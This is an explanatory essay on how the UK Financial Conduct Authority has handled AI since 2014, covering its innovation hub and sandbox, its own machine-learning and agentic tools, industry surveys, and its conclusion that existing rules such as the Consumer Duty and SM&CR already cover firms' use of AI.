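# How the UK Financial Conduct Authority came to deal with artificial intelligence, from 2014 onwards

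## Why did a financial regulator start helping innovators, and where did AI fit in?

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) regulates how financial firms in the United Kingdom treat their customers and behave in markets. Since 2014 it has dealt with artificial intelligence (AI) in three ways: it helps firms with new products, uses machine learning in its own work, and writes policy and guidance on how firms may use AI. Its help for firms began with a very small team that answered start-ups' questions about the rules. For years AI was a minor part of the team's work.

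The FCA opened on 1 April 2013, after Parliament broke up the Financial Services Authority (FSA), which had overseen nearly the whole sector through the crisis of 2007–09. The Bank of England became responsible for the stability of the financial system. Its new arm, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), supervises the soundness of banks, insurers and the largest investment firms, mostly by checking that they hold enough capital to survive losses. The FCA regulates conduct, so it also supervises large banks, checking, for example, whether they are mis-selling mortgages.

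The law gives the FCA three operational objectives: to protect consumers, to protect the integrity of the financial system, and to promote effective competition in consumers' interests. The competition objective, which had no equivalent at the FSA, explains why the FCA began helping innovators in 2014. Its secondary objective, to support the growth and international competitiveness of the UK economy, cannot be the reason because Parliament added it only in 2023.

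### Project Innovate

The new regulator soon had a reputation for severity. Jones (2014), in *UK watchdog wants an 'innovation heaven' in financial products*, reported for Reuters that lawyers called the FCA heavy-handed and accused it of in effect vetoing new products. Some severity was intended, since the FCA was created in response to decades of mis-selling, from loan insurance to pensions. But on 29 May 2014 its chief executive, Martin Wheatley, in *Making innovation work for firms and consumers*, announced Project Innovate, a programme for firms whose ideas the rules did not clearly address.

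The FCA set out the detail on 11 July in *Project Innovate* (2014), a short call for input. It proposed an "Incubator" to prepare small firms for authorisation (the licence a firm needs before it can carry on regulated business) and an Innovation Hub to give them a named contact afterwards. Small firms normally had no supervisor of their own, only a contact centre. The FCA also said it would not accredit or endorse anyone, a promise it later found hard to keep.

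The FCA received 69 written answers and heard from 84 people at six roundtables. According to its feedback statement, *Project Innovate* (2014), the overwhelming majority reacted very positively. The law firm RPC, in its own *Project Innovate*, saw a "backlash of criticism". Both descriptions are fair, since firms welcomed help with a regime they disliked. They complained of rules designed around traditional products, legal bills, a slow and paper-based authorisation process, and banks that would not open accounts for start-ups.

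Two objections were more fundamental. Established firms pay the FCA's levies, and some asked why they should fund free advice for their competitors. Wheatley pointed out in *Innovation* that regulated firms could use the service too, and that the largest already had direct access to the FCA through their supervisors. Other respondents asked why the FCA did not simplify authorisation for every applicant instead of guiding a selected few through it. The FCA replied only that the new service would leave the process unchanged, which more or less conceded their point.

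The Innovation Hub opened on 28 October 2014. By then the FCA had dropped the word "Incubator", which confused people, and put everything under the Hub. A firm that qualified got a case officer before it applied for authorisation and support for up to a year afterwards. It could also get either individual guidance on the rules, which was formal and slow but which it could rely on, or an "informal steer", which was a quick first view from the FCA, based on incomplete information, that the firm used at its own risk. The Hub's other task was to find rules that needed to change.

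Jessica Rusu, who has led the FCA's data, technology and innovation division since 2021, recalled in *Ten years of FCA innovation* (2024) that Project Innovate had two people in 2014. She put the innovation staff at over 30 by October 2024. AIR's *The FCA's Innovation Journey* (2021) gives a higher figure, more than a hundred in 2019, for a division that also included data science and the FCA's own supervisory technology. Lukas May was the named contact on both 2014 papers. Christopher Woolard, director of strategy and competition and later an executive director, oversaw the team and became the programme's public voice after Wheatley left the FCA in September 2015.

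By its first anniversary, the Hub had helped over 175 businesses, five of which had been authorised. Big firms mostly stayed away, and in mid-2015 the FCA called its lack of contact with them "a missed opportunity".

### The Regulatory Sandbox

Advice could not remove the need for a firm to be authorised before it provided financial services. Providing them without authorisation is a criminal offence, as Bob Ferguson of the FCA noted in a slide presentation, *Regulation and innovation* (2016). So a start-up had to complete the whole authorisation process before it could find out whether anybody wanted its product. The government's chief scientific adviser had recommended a way round this, and the Treasury asked the FCA whether it was feasible.

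In November 2015, the FCA's *Regulatory sandbox* proposed a "safe space" where firms could test products on real customers without immediately meeting every normal requirement. To enter, a firm had to meet five criteria. Its product had to serve the UK financial sector, be new or significantly different, and offer consumers an identifiable benefit. The firm also had to show a real need for the sandbox and have researched the rules and risks.

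Once a firm was accepted, a case officer worked with it to set the scale of the test, the measures of success, the safeguards and the reporting. The FCA then chose from four legal tools.

| Tool | What it did for the firm | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted authorisation | Let an unauthorised firm trade on a small scale, under requirements scaled to the test | The firm still had to apply, and EU law fixed some requirements |
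| Individual guidance | Gave the FCA's reading of a rule, on which the firm could safely act | Took a lot of FCA staff time |
| Waiver | Let the firm depart from a particular rule during the test | The FCA could not waive rules that came from EU law |
| No-enforcement letter | Promised no FCA action if the firm kept to the agreed terms | Left the firm open to claims from its customers |

Protecting customers during the tests was difficult. The FCA considered asking customers for informed consent, as in a clinical trial, or making every firm prove that it could repay all losses, but it settled on deciding case by case. It required extra capital from one firm that promised to sell a customer's house within 90 days or lend the customer 95% of its value interest-free. Firms that sent money abroad through digital currencies often had to guarantee refunds. Every firm needed an exit plan so that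 it could end its test at any point with little harm to customers. After the test, the firm wrote a report, the FCA reviewed it, and the firm decided whether to launch. A firm with restricted authorisation then applied to have the restrictions lifted.

Applications to the sandbox opened on 9 May 2016 according to JD Supra's *FinTech launch of FCA sandbox*, or in June according to the FCA. Firms entered in two cohorts a year until 2021, when the FCA began to take applications at any time.

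The FCA's *Regulatory sandbox lessons learned report* (2017) gives results for the first two cohorts. Of the 146 firms that applied, the FCA accepted 50, and 41 ran tests. In the first cohort, three quarters of accepted firms completed their tests. About 90% of those were moving towards a wider launch, and at least 40% had found investment during or after the test. Around a third changed their business model significantly because of what they learned. One firm in the two cohorts found too few customers and used its exit plan, and the FCA reasonably counted that experiment as a success.

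These are the FCA's own figures, with no comparison group. The FCA also recorded problems the sandbox could not fix. Banks kept refusing accounts to some participants, and start-ups that wanted to be insurers could not meet the entry requirements even for a small test. The FCA thought it was too early to draw robust conclusions about competition, the purpose of the whole exercise.

Later cohorts may have been less productive. The FCA's 2024 review, *10 Year Anniversary*, reports 629 sandbox applications and 172 acceptances up to the end of 2023. Only 44% of the accepted firms in wholesale finance ever tested, and only 36% of those in retail lending.

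### The claim about funding

One statistic recurs whenever the FCA describes the sandbox's success. In her anniversary speech Rusu cited an independent study which found that sandbox firms are 50% more likely to raise funding than their peers and raise 15% more on average. (She also said that the FCA launched the sandbox "10 years ago". Only Project Innovate was that old; the sandbox was eight.)

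The study exists, and it is a serious one. Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues (2020), in *Inside the Regulatory Sandbox*, took investment deals from 2014 to mid-2019 and looked at the first five cohorts, 118 firms in all. After they removed large firms and firms with missing data, 56 remained. Comparing these with ordinary start-ups would have been misleading, because the FCA picks firms that it thinks promising. So the economists first compared sandbox firms with each other, using the fact that some entered earlier than others. Without its control variables, their model is:

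y(f,t) = β · Post(f,t) + θ(f) + τ(t) + ε(f,t)

Here y is the funding of firm f in quarter t, measured as the logarithm of one plus the amount raised. Post is 0 before the firm enters the sandbox and 1 afterwards. The term θ accounts for everything permanent about the firm, τ accounts for whatever affected all firms in that quarter, and ε is what remains unexplained. The estimated effect of entry, β, was about 15%, or $700,000 on an average deal. A second comparison, of 54 sandbox firms matched with 158 similar firms that never entered, gave almost the same result.

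The 50% is a relative increase. In any one quarter a firm had a 6.1% chance of raising money, and entry added 3.1 percentage points, bringing it to about 9%. The 15% already reflects this higher chance, because the calculation includes the quarters in which firms raised nothing. The effect peaked in the third quarter after entry and had gone after about two years.

The economists found no rise in funding beforehand, which is evidence against the possibility that firms simply applied when they were about to raise money anyway. But 56 firms are too few to settle the question. The economists' own explanation is partly that case officers reduce legal uncertainty and partly that investors treat admission as a certificate of quality. The second part is hard to reconcile with the FCA's 2014 promise not to endorse anyone.

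Cornelli and colleagues say it was too soon after the sandbox opened to assess whether customers gained. The journal version, published four years later as *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2024), adds that sandbox firms survived longer and patented more, but these are still benefits to firms. The FCA claimed better outcomes for consumers in *The impact and effectiveness of Innovate* (2019), but it was evaluating its own work and described the evidence as early.

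### Automated advice and the first traces of AI

Wheatley raised AI at the start, but only as a question about the future. In the May 2014 speech he recalled the chess computer Deep Blue, mentioned "self-improving artificial intelligence", and asked whether machines might one day advise people with simple investment needs. His list of technologies in scope for Project Innovate ranged from big data analytics to crowdfunding but did not include AI. When he opened the Hub that October, he mentioned artificial intelligence only in a reference to the plot of *Dune*, in which it is illegal.

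The FCA's practical interest was in "robo-advice", in which software recommends investments based on a customer's answers to an online questionnaire. Face-to-face advice costs too much for people with small savings, and the FCA hoped that automation would reach them. It published draft guidance with the call for input in July 2014 and planned a themed week for September 2015. In summer 2016 it set up the Advice Unit, a team that gave regulatory feedback to firms building such services. Ellis reported in *FCA expands Advice Unit and receives another 77 bids for sandbox* that the unit began with nine firms. It soon widened its scope to mortgages, general insurance, debt, and financial guidance that stops short of advice.

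To limit the risk of bad automated advice in the sandbox, the FCA had a qualified adviser check the algorithm's output in most tests. One firm sent customers their report automatically but told them not to act on it until a second message confirmed that the advice was suitable. Firms also tested biometrics early on. One let customers use them to log in, pay and prove their identity, and another used facial recognition to help advisers assess clients' appetite for risk.

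Blockchain drew far more attention, with 17 firms in the first two cohorts using some form of it. The FCA later counted about 370 applications involving "algorithms or AI" up to the end of 2023, or 14% of the 2,629 made to the Hub's successor service and the sandbox. Even that figure overstates AI's share, because the category includes simple algorithms that don't learn from data. Half of the 370 concerned consumer investments, where robo-advice was still the most common model. AI accounted for a much larger share only in the Digital Sandbox, an online environment for developing early ideas, which became permanent in August 2023. There it made up 42% of applications.

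## How did the FCA come to use machine learning in its own work?

While the innovation team helped start-ups with robo-advice, economists elsewhere in the FCA were trying machine learning on the FCA's own problems. They had plenty of data. In 2017 the FCA regulated about 56,000 firms and received details of over 20 million share transactions a day, which it checked for insider trading. Its first data strategy, in 2013, had dealt with collecting and managing such data. Stefan Hunt, who according to the Oxford Mathematical Institute founded the FCA's Behavioural Economics and Data Science Unit, had a more ambitious idea for using it.

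### Hunt's case for machine learning

*From Maps to Apps* (Hunt, 2017), a lecture given on 19 October 2017, defined machine learning as the ability to learn patterns from many examples without explicit programming. Artificial intelligence is a broader field that also includes automated reasoning. Hunt avoided the term "artificial intelligence" because he thought it was overhyped.

Hunt's main argument was that much regulation amounts to recognising patterns. A supervisor who picks a few firms to investigate out of thousands is predicting that those firms are more likely to have a problem. Someone who decides whether an advert is misleading is also predicting, in Hunt's sense, because she works out something unknown from what she can see. A computer can learn a task from past cases if the task comes up often and has a clear outcome. Routine checking of adverts meets these conditions much better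 than detecting a rare new type of fraud.

Hunt's most detailed example was a study of overdrafts. The FCA had every transaction from 2015 and 2016 on 1.5 million current accounts, 250,000 from each of the six biggest providers. About a quarter of customers used arranged overdrafts, which the bank had agreed in advance, and about a quarter used unarranged ones. A small group paid most of the charges, and the FCA wanted to know what was happening to them.

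Hunt's team used a clustering algorithm, which puts accounts with similar histories together without any prior information about which account belongs where. (Data scientists call this unsupervised learning.) It produced four groups of overdraft user:

- people who were overdrawn occasionally, for short spells
- people who were overdrawn occasionally, for long spells
- more intensive users
- persistent users, who tended to be back in credit only around payday

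The persistent users of arranged overdrafts were overdrawn almost constantly. Among users of unarranged overdrafts, the persistent group was much smaller and borrowed heavily for only about six months. Hunt said this difference changed how he thought about the failures in the market. A sudden bad spell raises the question of what caused it and what ended it, while a permanent overdraft looks more like a long-term loan. The FCA was then considering low-balance alerts, which would presumably help people who overdrew by accident more than people who were overdrawn every month.

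Hunt also claimed, too strongly, that clustering minimises bias because it does not rely on human judgement. His team chose how many groups the algorithm would find, and a different number would have given a different picture of the market.

### Predicting which firms will break the rules

For prediction, analysts use supervised learning, which means training a model on past cases whose outcome they know. Hunt's example used the same accounts to predict who would pay an unarranged overdraft charge the next year, from only each customer's age and overdraft limit. Logistic regression, a standard statistical method, separates the likely payers from the rest with a single line, and it was right 63% of the time.

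A decision tree divides the customers with a yes/no question, such as whether the person is younger than 48, then divides each group again, and stops when further questions no longer help much. The tree was right 65% of the time. A random forest, which combines hundreds or thousands of slightly different trees, was right 68% of the time. Unlike a single tree, it contains tens of thousands of questions, which is too many for anyone to follow.

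Complicated models also tend to "overfit", meaning that they match the quirks of the data they learned from and then predict badly on new data. To guard against this, analysts hold back part of the data and test the finished model only on that part.

The FCA tried using these methods to predict "risk events" at investment managers, such as suspected insider trading or a fund manager buying investments that the fund's literature had ruled out. Hunt's team combined the FCA's many datasets on these firms, trained a model on the records for 2014 and 2015, and tested it on those for 2016. Risk events occurred at 54% of the firms in the group the model rated riskiest and 8% of those in the group it rated safest. The useful signals included a firm's governance, its staff's experience and how it paid them.

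That is a wide gap, but supervisors had not yet used the model when Hunt described it. He said other models were in use and had led to new cases, but did not say how many.

The FCA's records are also a problem, because a regulator finds misconduct mostly where it looks for it. A model trained on them may pick out the firms the FCA used to investigate instead of the firms that misbehave. Hunt illustrated this with an example from American courts. If judges never grant bail to some group of defendants, nobody can find out how many of them would have reoffended. To reduce the bias, Hunt's team chose variables that were less likely to single out firms the FCA had already studied, and penalised the model for merely reproducing past patterns. These steps probably helped but did not remove the bias, since the 2016 records used for the test would have had similar gaps.

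Treating a firm as suspect because a model gave it a high score may be unfair. Hunt said the score would only help supervisors decide where to look. People would still follow the FCA's established procedures to determine whether a firm was at fault, and they would often have information that the model lacked, such as what they had learned on a recent visit. He called the algorithms "decision prosthetics". This answers the most serious objection, that a firm could be found at fault because of its score alone. But an investigation is a burden even on an innocent firm, and with a random forest the FCA would struggle to explain why it had picked that firm.

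Hunt thought machine learning might make the FCA about 25% more effective at deterring or detecting misconduct. He based this on two American studies, neither of them about finance. A trial of crime prediction by the Los Angeles police had reduced crime by 7.4%, and a simulation of bail decisions suggested that an algorithm could cut crime by released defendants by 24.8%. Hunt reasoned that FCA supervisors were more like judges than police officers, so he used the higher number. He admitted that nobody yet knew what the gain would be.

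His claims about the effort involved were better supported. By one estimate, data scientists spend 80% of their time on a typical project finding, cleaning and combining data. Much of the FCA's work over the next few years was of this kind.

### The 2020 data strategy and the pressure behind it

In January 2020 the FCA published a new data strategy that went well beyond the data collection and management of 2013. The FCA planned a central data science hub, data science units in its divisions, and models to predict harm to consumers.

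By then the FCA needed to show that it could act faster. A year earlier London Capital & Finance, a firm it had authorised, had collapsed after selling about £237 million of high-risk bonds to more than 11,000 people. At the Treasury's direction, Dame Elizabeth Gloster, a former Court of Appeal judge, investigated how the FCA had supervised the firm. She concluded in December 2020 that it had not supervised the firm effectively. She recommended, among other things, a single electronic system that would hold everything the FCA knew about a firm and send automated alerts, possibly based on machine learning, when warning signs appeared.

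Gloster reported eleven months after the FCA published its data strategy, so her findings cannot have prompted it, but they made it much harder to argue against. Software would have solved only part of the problem she described, because members of the public had warned the FCA about London Capital & Finance and its staff had failed to act on the warnings.

When Nikhil Rathi became chief executive in October 2020, he said the FCA would become as much a regulator of data and technology as of financial services, a promise he recalled in *Rethinking regulation for the age of AI* (Rathi, 2026). In 2021 the FCA created the Data, Technology and Innovation division and hired Rusu, who had worked at eBay, to run it as chief data, information and intelligence officer. This put the innovation staff, the data scientists and the FCA's main computer systems under one executive.

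### What the 2022 figures measure

The FCA's *Data strategy update 2022* reported that the FCA had moved its data centre to the cloud, built a "data lake" (a central store for all its data) and set up the planned data science units. Staff in authorisation, supervision and enforcement could use a tool called Single View, which showed each firm's key data and risk indicators in one place, much as Gloster had recommended.

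The FCA also used software to find scam websites, scanning about 100,000 newly created sites a day for features typical of fraud. The trade publication A-Team Insight attributes this work to the FCA's Advanced Analytics Unit, which also monitors social media. When the FCA identified a fraudulent site, it published a warning to consumers and asked the company that had registered or hosted the site to take it down. The FCA acknowledged at the time that it had no power to force anyone to do so.

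| Figure the FCA gave | What it measures |
|---|---|
| About 100,000 new websites scanned a day | Activity |
| 1,966 additions to the warning list, May 2021 to April 2022 | Activity: the number of warnings published |
| 564 promotions amended or withdrawn in 2021 | A change in what consumers saw, and so the closest to harm prevented |
| Action on more than 100 firms at risk of failure since 2020 | Intervention, with an unknown effect on customers' losses |
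| Time to assess low-risk cases cut by half | The FCA's efficiency |
| £20 million of savings | The FCA's efficiency, by its own estimate |

None of these figures measures how much harm the FCA prevented. The 564 promotions come closest, because an advert cannot mislead anyone once a firm has withdrawn it. The number was double that of previous years, possibly because detection had improved, but there may also have been more bad adverts to find. The FCA did not estimate how many people would have lost money by acting on them.

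The warning list prevents harm less directly, since it helps only people who check it before they pay. The FCA described the 1,966 entries as "firms" in the update and, more accurately, as "possible scams" in its announcement.

Rathi cited an estimate by UK Finance, the industry's trade body, that payment fraud cost the country almost £1.3 billion in 2025. Two thirds of the cases in which victims authorised the payment themselves began on social media or messaging platforms, so scanning new websites would miss many of them.

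It is also unclear how much of this was machine learning. The FCA used the term only once in its text, about a forum on AI in financial markets that it had run with the Bank of England. It preferred the vaguer term "advanced analytics" for its own tools. One of them, the Decision Hub, helped staff to sort and close cases. The FCA described it as rules-based, which puts it outside Hunt's definition. Five years after Hunt's lecture, the FCA had better data and faster searches, but it published no results for the kind of predictive model he had described.

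### Towards an "agentic regulator"

By the mid-2020s the FCA was using tools that it called AI. Its Supervision Hub, which handles enquiries from the public, uses predictive AI to give staff information during calls and a voice bot to direct consumers to the right organisation. The FCA has also experimented with large language models, the technology behind chatbots. For 2026/27 it planned an AI tool, built by its own staff, to speed up authorisation, which firms had called slow and paper-based in 2014.

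In March 2026 the FCA also hired an outside company, the American software firm Palantir, on a three-month trial contract to look for signs of fraud, money laundering and insider trading in the data lake. FStech's *Palantir wins FCA contract to analyse sensitive UK data* reported a price of more than £30,000 a week and said that the data included case files, consumer complaints and reports of suspected wrongdoing.

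MPs on the Treasury Committee asked whether Palantir could see confidential information and whether it was becoming too dominant in public contracts. According to FStech's *FCA defends Palantir deal as MPs raise data concerns*, the FCA replied that the company would have no access to sensitive regulatory intelligence. That is hard to reconcile with the earlier description of the data, unless the FCA defined "sensitive" narrowly or had removed much of the data first.

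The FCA next looked at agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out tasks on someone's behalf instead of only answering questions. In June 2026 Rathi said the FCA was exploring using such a system as a "first responder" in wholesale markets, where banks, funds and other professionals trade with one another. The system would work through a billion rows of data a day to help supervisors tackle market abuse faster.

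On 19 October the FCA announced that it planned to become an "agentic regulator". It would automate more of its supervision, analyse what firms were doing and step in sooner when it saw a problem, according to Law360's *FCA Plans 'Agentic' Shift To AI-Powered Supervision*. Rusu discussed the work the same day in a speech at a Bloomberg event, *Building the future of finance in the age of AI* (Rusu, 2026). The tools she described included a "market first responder agent" and would help supervise the transaction reports of about 9,000 smaller wholesale firms, according to EconoTimes' *FCA Official Says Hundreds Applied for Senior AI Roles as Oversight Grows*. She argued that automation would leave supervisors more time for complex work. The FCA was also recruiting a head of agentic AI and data science research, whose duties would include governing its models.

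Part of the reason is workload. The government has decided to make the FCA the anti-money-laundering supervisor for lawyers, accountants, and trust and company service providers, which would add about 60,000 businesses to the roughly 35,500 firms whose conduct it already regulates. PYMNTS argued in *Watchdogs Build Their Own Agents to Keep Up* (2026) that the caseload would multiply overnight and that staff alone could not cope. The claim about staff is more convincing than the claim about speed, because the change still needs legislation and the FCA expects to phase it in between late 2028 and 2030.

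Deloitte's *The future of AI regulation in UK financial services* predicted that supervision would soon "feel very different" to firms. The prediction drew on the Mills Review, a study of AI that the FCA's board had commissioned.

In a speech prepared for the City of London's annual City Dinner on 22 October, Rathi suggested that AI agents could review cases, bring together firms' returns and the FCA's intelligence, and flag gaps or worrying details, according to EconoTimes' *U.K. Watchdog Weighs AI Assistance for Regulatory Case Reviews*. But human specialists would still make the difficult judgments, such as whether an AI system had manipulated a market or whether a risk threatened the wider financial system. He gave no timetable for introducing the agents.

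Hunt had made much the same distinction in 2017, but his models only gave supervisors a risk score, and the supervisors then examined the firm themselves. An agent that assembles the case file also influences which evidence supervisors see, so a human decision at the end is a weaker safeguard than it was then.

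## How did the FCA conclude that its existing rules already cover AI?

While the FCA was building its own models, banks and insurers were building theirs, and the FCA had to decide whether these firms needed new rules. It concluded that they did not. Christopher Woolard, who oversaw the innovation programme, gave that answer provisionally in 2019, and the FCA published it in full in April 2024. In between, the FCA asked firms how they used AI and what they thought of the existing rules, and it relied heavily on their responses.

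### Sufficient "for now"

The Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, held a conference on AI ethics in finance on 16 July 2019. In his speech there, *The future of regulation*, Woolard (2019) said that firms' use of AI was "nascent" and mostly limited to the back office. He said some large firms were being very cautious. Others had not thought about the ethical questions at all, which worried him.

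Woolard argued against a single approach to AI because the harm it can do depends on what a firm uses it for. Trading algorithms can set off a flash crash, in which prices collapse within minutes, while a model that prices insurance may set unfair premiums for some people. The FCA would therefore work out what harm each use might cause and then choose a safeguard.

He was less sure what to do about explanations. If a firm refuses someone a mortgage, he said, "we need to be able to point to the reasons why". Complex machine learning does not automatically produce reasons. A firm can choose a simpler algorithm that people can follow, but it may predict less accurately. Hunt's overdraft models had shown this trade-off on a small scale, since the most accurate was the one nobody could follow. Woolard also asked who the explanation was for, since an expert, a chief executive and a customer would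 each need a different one. He left both questions open and said current rules were sufficient "for now".

To make progress on them, he announced a joint project with the Turing Institute. Its main product was *AI in Financial Services*, a report by Florian Ostmann and Cosmina Dorobantu that the Institute published in June 2021. They distinguished between information about how a system works and information about how people designed, tested and now run it. The distinction was useful because a firm that cannot explain every output of a model can still show how it checked the model for bias. But Ostmann and Dorobantu did not say how much accuracy firms should give up for a clearer explanation.

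### What firms said they were doing

Woolard based the word "nascent" on a survey by the FCA and the Bank of England, which they published three months later. The results do not entirely support him. In the Bank of England's *Machine learning in UK financial services* (2019), two thirds of respondents already used machine learning in some form. Customer services and marketing were among the most common uses, although Woolard had described customer-facing technology as largely exploratory. However, the median firm used machine learning in only two areas of its business, which does support his description.

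The regulators have repeated the survey three times, most recently in the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services*, published on 26 October 2026.

| Edition | Replies | Share using AI or machine learning | Main uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 106, from almost 300 firms asked | Two thirds | Detecting fraud and money laundering; customer services and marketing |
| 2022 | 71, from 168 firms asked | 58%, with a further 14% planning to | Customer engagement; risk management |
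| 2024 | 118 | 75%, with a further 10% planning to | Internal processes; cybersecurity; fraud detection |
| 2026 | 196, of which 105 completed the full survey | 86% | Operations and IT |

These figures are poor evidence of a trend. The Bank of England's *Machine learning in UK financial services* (2022) gave a figure of 72%, compared with 67% for 2019, but the 72% included firms that were still developing their systems. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) put actual use in 2022 at 58%, which would mean that fewer firms used machine learning in 2022 than in 2019. It is more likely that different firms replied, or that some firms in 2019 counted trials as use, than that use fell.

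The 2022 sample was also weakest among the firms the FCA most needed to learn about. Of the firms that the FCA surveyed, 21% replied, compared with 70% of those that the Bank surveyed. No small fintech firm or start-up replied, so the FCA learned almost nothing from the survey about the kind of company its Innovation Hub was set up to help. Berchem's *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services* (2026) noted that the 2026 survey was voluntary and urged firms to take part. According to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), the regulators warned against comparing its results directly with those of earlier years.

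The surveys are more useful as evidence of how firms use AI. In 2024, 55% of uses involved some automated decision-making, but only 2% were fully autonomous. In 2026, 80% of the firms that completed the full survey had deployed AI agents, but only 2% had given any agent broad autonomy. No more than 9% expected to let agents carry out sensitive tasks, such as executing trades or starting payments, within a year.

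In the 2024 survey, 34% of firms said they completely understood the AI they used, and 46% said they only partly understood it. Firms attributed their partial understanding largely to models they had bought in. Outside suppliers provided 17% of AI uses in 2022, 33% in 2024 and 39% in 2026. The FCA's approach makes each firm responsible for what its systems do, and a firm that does not fully understand them will find that responsibility harder to meet. The FCA did not have the 2024 findings when it settled its policy, because the survey came out seven months after the AI Update.

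The FCA knew that firms wanted help with the rules. In 2019 firms said that regulation was not a barrier to machine learning, but that more guidance on interpreting the rules would help. By 2022 almost half said that FCA or PRA rules constrained them, and a quarter of firms attributed this to a lack of clarity.

### Asking the industry

The 2019 survey had also shown a need for more discussion between regulators and firms. In 2020 the Bank and the FCA set up the AI Public-Private Forum, which brought together experts from finance, technology companies and universities, according to PwC's *UK regulators explore Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2022). The forum looked at the barriers to using AI in finance and how to manage its risks, covering data, models and governance. In its final report in February 2022, it called on regulators to clarify how existing rules applied to AI.

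The regulators responded with a discussion paper, *DP5/22*, which the Bank of England issued jointly with the FCA and PRA on 11 October 2022. According to The Paypers, it covered whether regulators should define AI, what benefits and harms AI might bring, and how the current rules could apply. The regulators also asked whether every firm should have a senior manager dedicated to AI.

While the regulators were considering the replies, Nikhil Rathi gave a speech on Big Tech and AI in July 2023. He said that the FCA regulated the use and effects of technology in finance, not the technology itself. He suggested that the existing rules on senior managers gave the FCA a way to hold firms to account for AI, although he acknowledged calls in Parliament for a special regime for the people who run AI systems. He also said that the largest technology companies might use their data to gain an unfair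 advantage in financial services. By April 2024 the FCA had made Big Tech a priority, Mondaq reported.

The FCA (2023) published a feedback statement, FS2/23, with the Bank on 26 October. Most of the 54 respondents opposed a legal definition of AI, partly because it would soon be out of date. Respondents also thought firms' existing governance was good enough without a dedicated senior manager. But they found the rules on data fragmented between regulators, were concerned about bias and bought-in models, and wanted "live" guidance, which regulators would keep up to date with examples of good practice. The regulators summarised the responses without proposing any policy.

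The FCA later cited the replies as support for its approach. They deserve some weight, because firms know their own systems best, but many came from firms that new rules would have bound, or from their trade bodies. techUK, the technology industry's trade association, called in its response, *Financial Regulators' Proposed Policymaking Approach to AI/ML*, for any future approach to be "pro-innovation, risk-based and outcomes-focused", and the FCA soon described its own approach in much the same words.

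### The AI Update

In a white paper of March 2023, the government set out five principles for AI and left existing regulators to apply them. In February 2024 it asked the main regulators to explain by the end of April how they were approaching AI and whether they had the skills to regulate it, according to JD Supra. The FCA published its answer, the AI Update, on 22 April, the same day the Bank and the PRA published theirs.

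In the FCA's *AI Update*, it took the government's principles one at a time and listed existing rules that serve each of them.

| Government principle | Main rules the FCA pointed to |
|---|---|
| Safety, security and robustness | Duties to act with skill and care and to manage risk; rules on outsourcing and on keeping important services running |
| Fairness | The Consumer Duty; guidance on vulnerable customers; equality and data protection law, which other bodies enforce |
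| Transparency and explainability | Duties to act in good faith and communicate clearly; data protection law |
| Accountability and governance | Rules on management and internal controls; the Senior Managers and Certification Regime |
| Contestability and redress | Rules on handling complaints; the Financial Ombudsman Service |

Two of these matter most. The first is the Consumer Duty, in force since July 2023, which requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. Firms must act in good faith, avoid causing foreseeable harm, and help customers to pursue their financial objectives. At least once a year, a firm's board must review evidence on whether customers are getting good outcomes and agree a plan to fix any problems. Because the duty concerns results, it applies whether an algorithm or an employee makes the decision.

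The Senior Managers and Certification Regime (SM&CR) makes named senior managers answerable for parts of a firm's business. Each has a written statement of responsibilities and must take reasonable steps to keep their part under control. In banks, insurers and the largest other firms, the head of operations is normally responsible for technology and the chief risk officer for risk controls. These firms must also assign every remaining activity to a senior manager, so a senior manager is responsible for any AI they use. Smaller firms do not have to assign every activity, but their senior managers still have written responsibilities.

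The FCA's existing rules cover transparency least well. The FCA admitted that they do not specifically address whether AI systems are transparent or explainable. Woolard had put this issue first among the unanswered questions in 2019, and five years later the FCA could point only to general duties.

For the next 12 months, the FCA planned more research than regulation. It would run the third survey, study how firms were deploying AI, and work with other regulators on research into deepfakes and a pilot advice service for AI and digital businesses. It would also explore an "AI Sandbox" where firms could test systems before those systems caused any harm. The FCA left open the option of changing its rules but did not say what would prompt a change.

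### How the rules apply to a refused loan

Suppose a woman applies online for a personal loan, and the bank's model rejects her application without any employee looking at it.

The Consumer Duty governs the design of the model. The bank does not have to lend to her, and the FCA accepted in the Update that AI risk assessments will leave some customers better off than others and may exclude some altogether. But if the model embeds or amplifies bias, so that some groups get worse results, the bank might not be acting in good faith unless it can objectively justify the difference. The Equality Act 2010 separately prohibits discrimination on grounds such as race, sex and disability, and the Equality and Human Rights Commission enforces it.

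Under the SM&CR, the senior manager responsible for lending answers for the bank's use of the model. The head of operations is likely to answer for the system the model runs on, and the chief risk officer for the controls around it. The regime is meant to stop executives from blaming someone else, but AI can easily spread responsibility again. In the 2024 survey, most firms named three or more people or bodies as accountable for their AI.

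The applicant's right to an explanation comes mostly from data protection law. For a significant decision made entirely by computer, the bank must give her "meaningful information about the logic involved". This information could be quite general. The bank might tell her that it considers income and credit history without saying which led to the refusal. The Consumer Duty also requires the bank to give customers the information they need to make decisions, but the FCA did not say how much a refused applicant should learn about the model.

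The law on automated decisions has changed since the Update. Article 22 of the UK's data protection regulation gave people a right not to be subject to such decisions, except where, for example, they had given explicit consent or the decision was necessary for a contract. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced it with Articles 22A to 22D, which let firms make these decisions on a much wider range of legal grounds. Tighter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health records. When the bank makes such a decision, it must tell the applicant, let her comment on and contest it, and have a person review it if she asks. The change probably matters less for loans than elsewhere, since lenders could often already rely on the contract exception.

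If she is still unhappy, she can complain to the bank, which normally has eight weeks to give its final response. She can then go to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which is free and can award redress.

This works well enough for a mistake in one person's file, such as a wrong income figure. It works much less well for bias, because she cannot tell from her own refusal whether the model is fair. Only the bank or a regulator can compare results across thousands of applicants, and firms do not always check. DIGIT reports that 94% of those completing the full 2026 survey had firm-wide AI policies, but only around half reported ongoing monitoring of their systems.

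### The case for the approach, and the doubts

The FCA mainly argues that many of the risks of AI are not unique to AI. A lender can discriminate with a spreadsheet, and a rule that applied only to AI would either miss this or duplicate the law that already prohibits it. The FCA also argues that rules about results last longer than rules about technology. Its history supports this, since rules built around traditional products had frustrated start-ups in 2014, and anyone writing a detailed AI rule in 2019 would not have anticipated chatbots or agents. Finally, the FCA must by law keep any burden proportionate to the expected benefit, which is difficult when it doesn't yet know how firms are using the technology.

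I find these arguments convincing as reasons not to write a separate AI rulebook.

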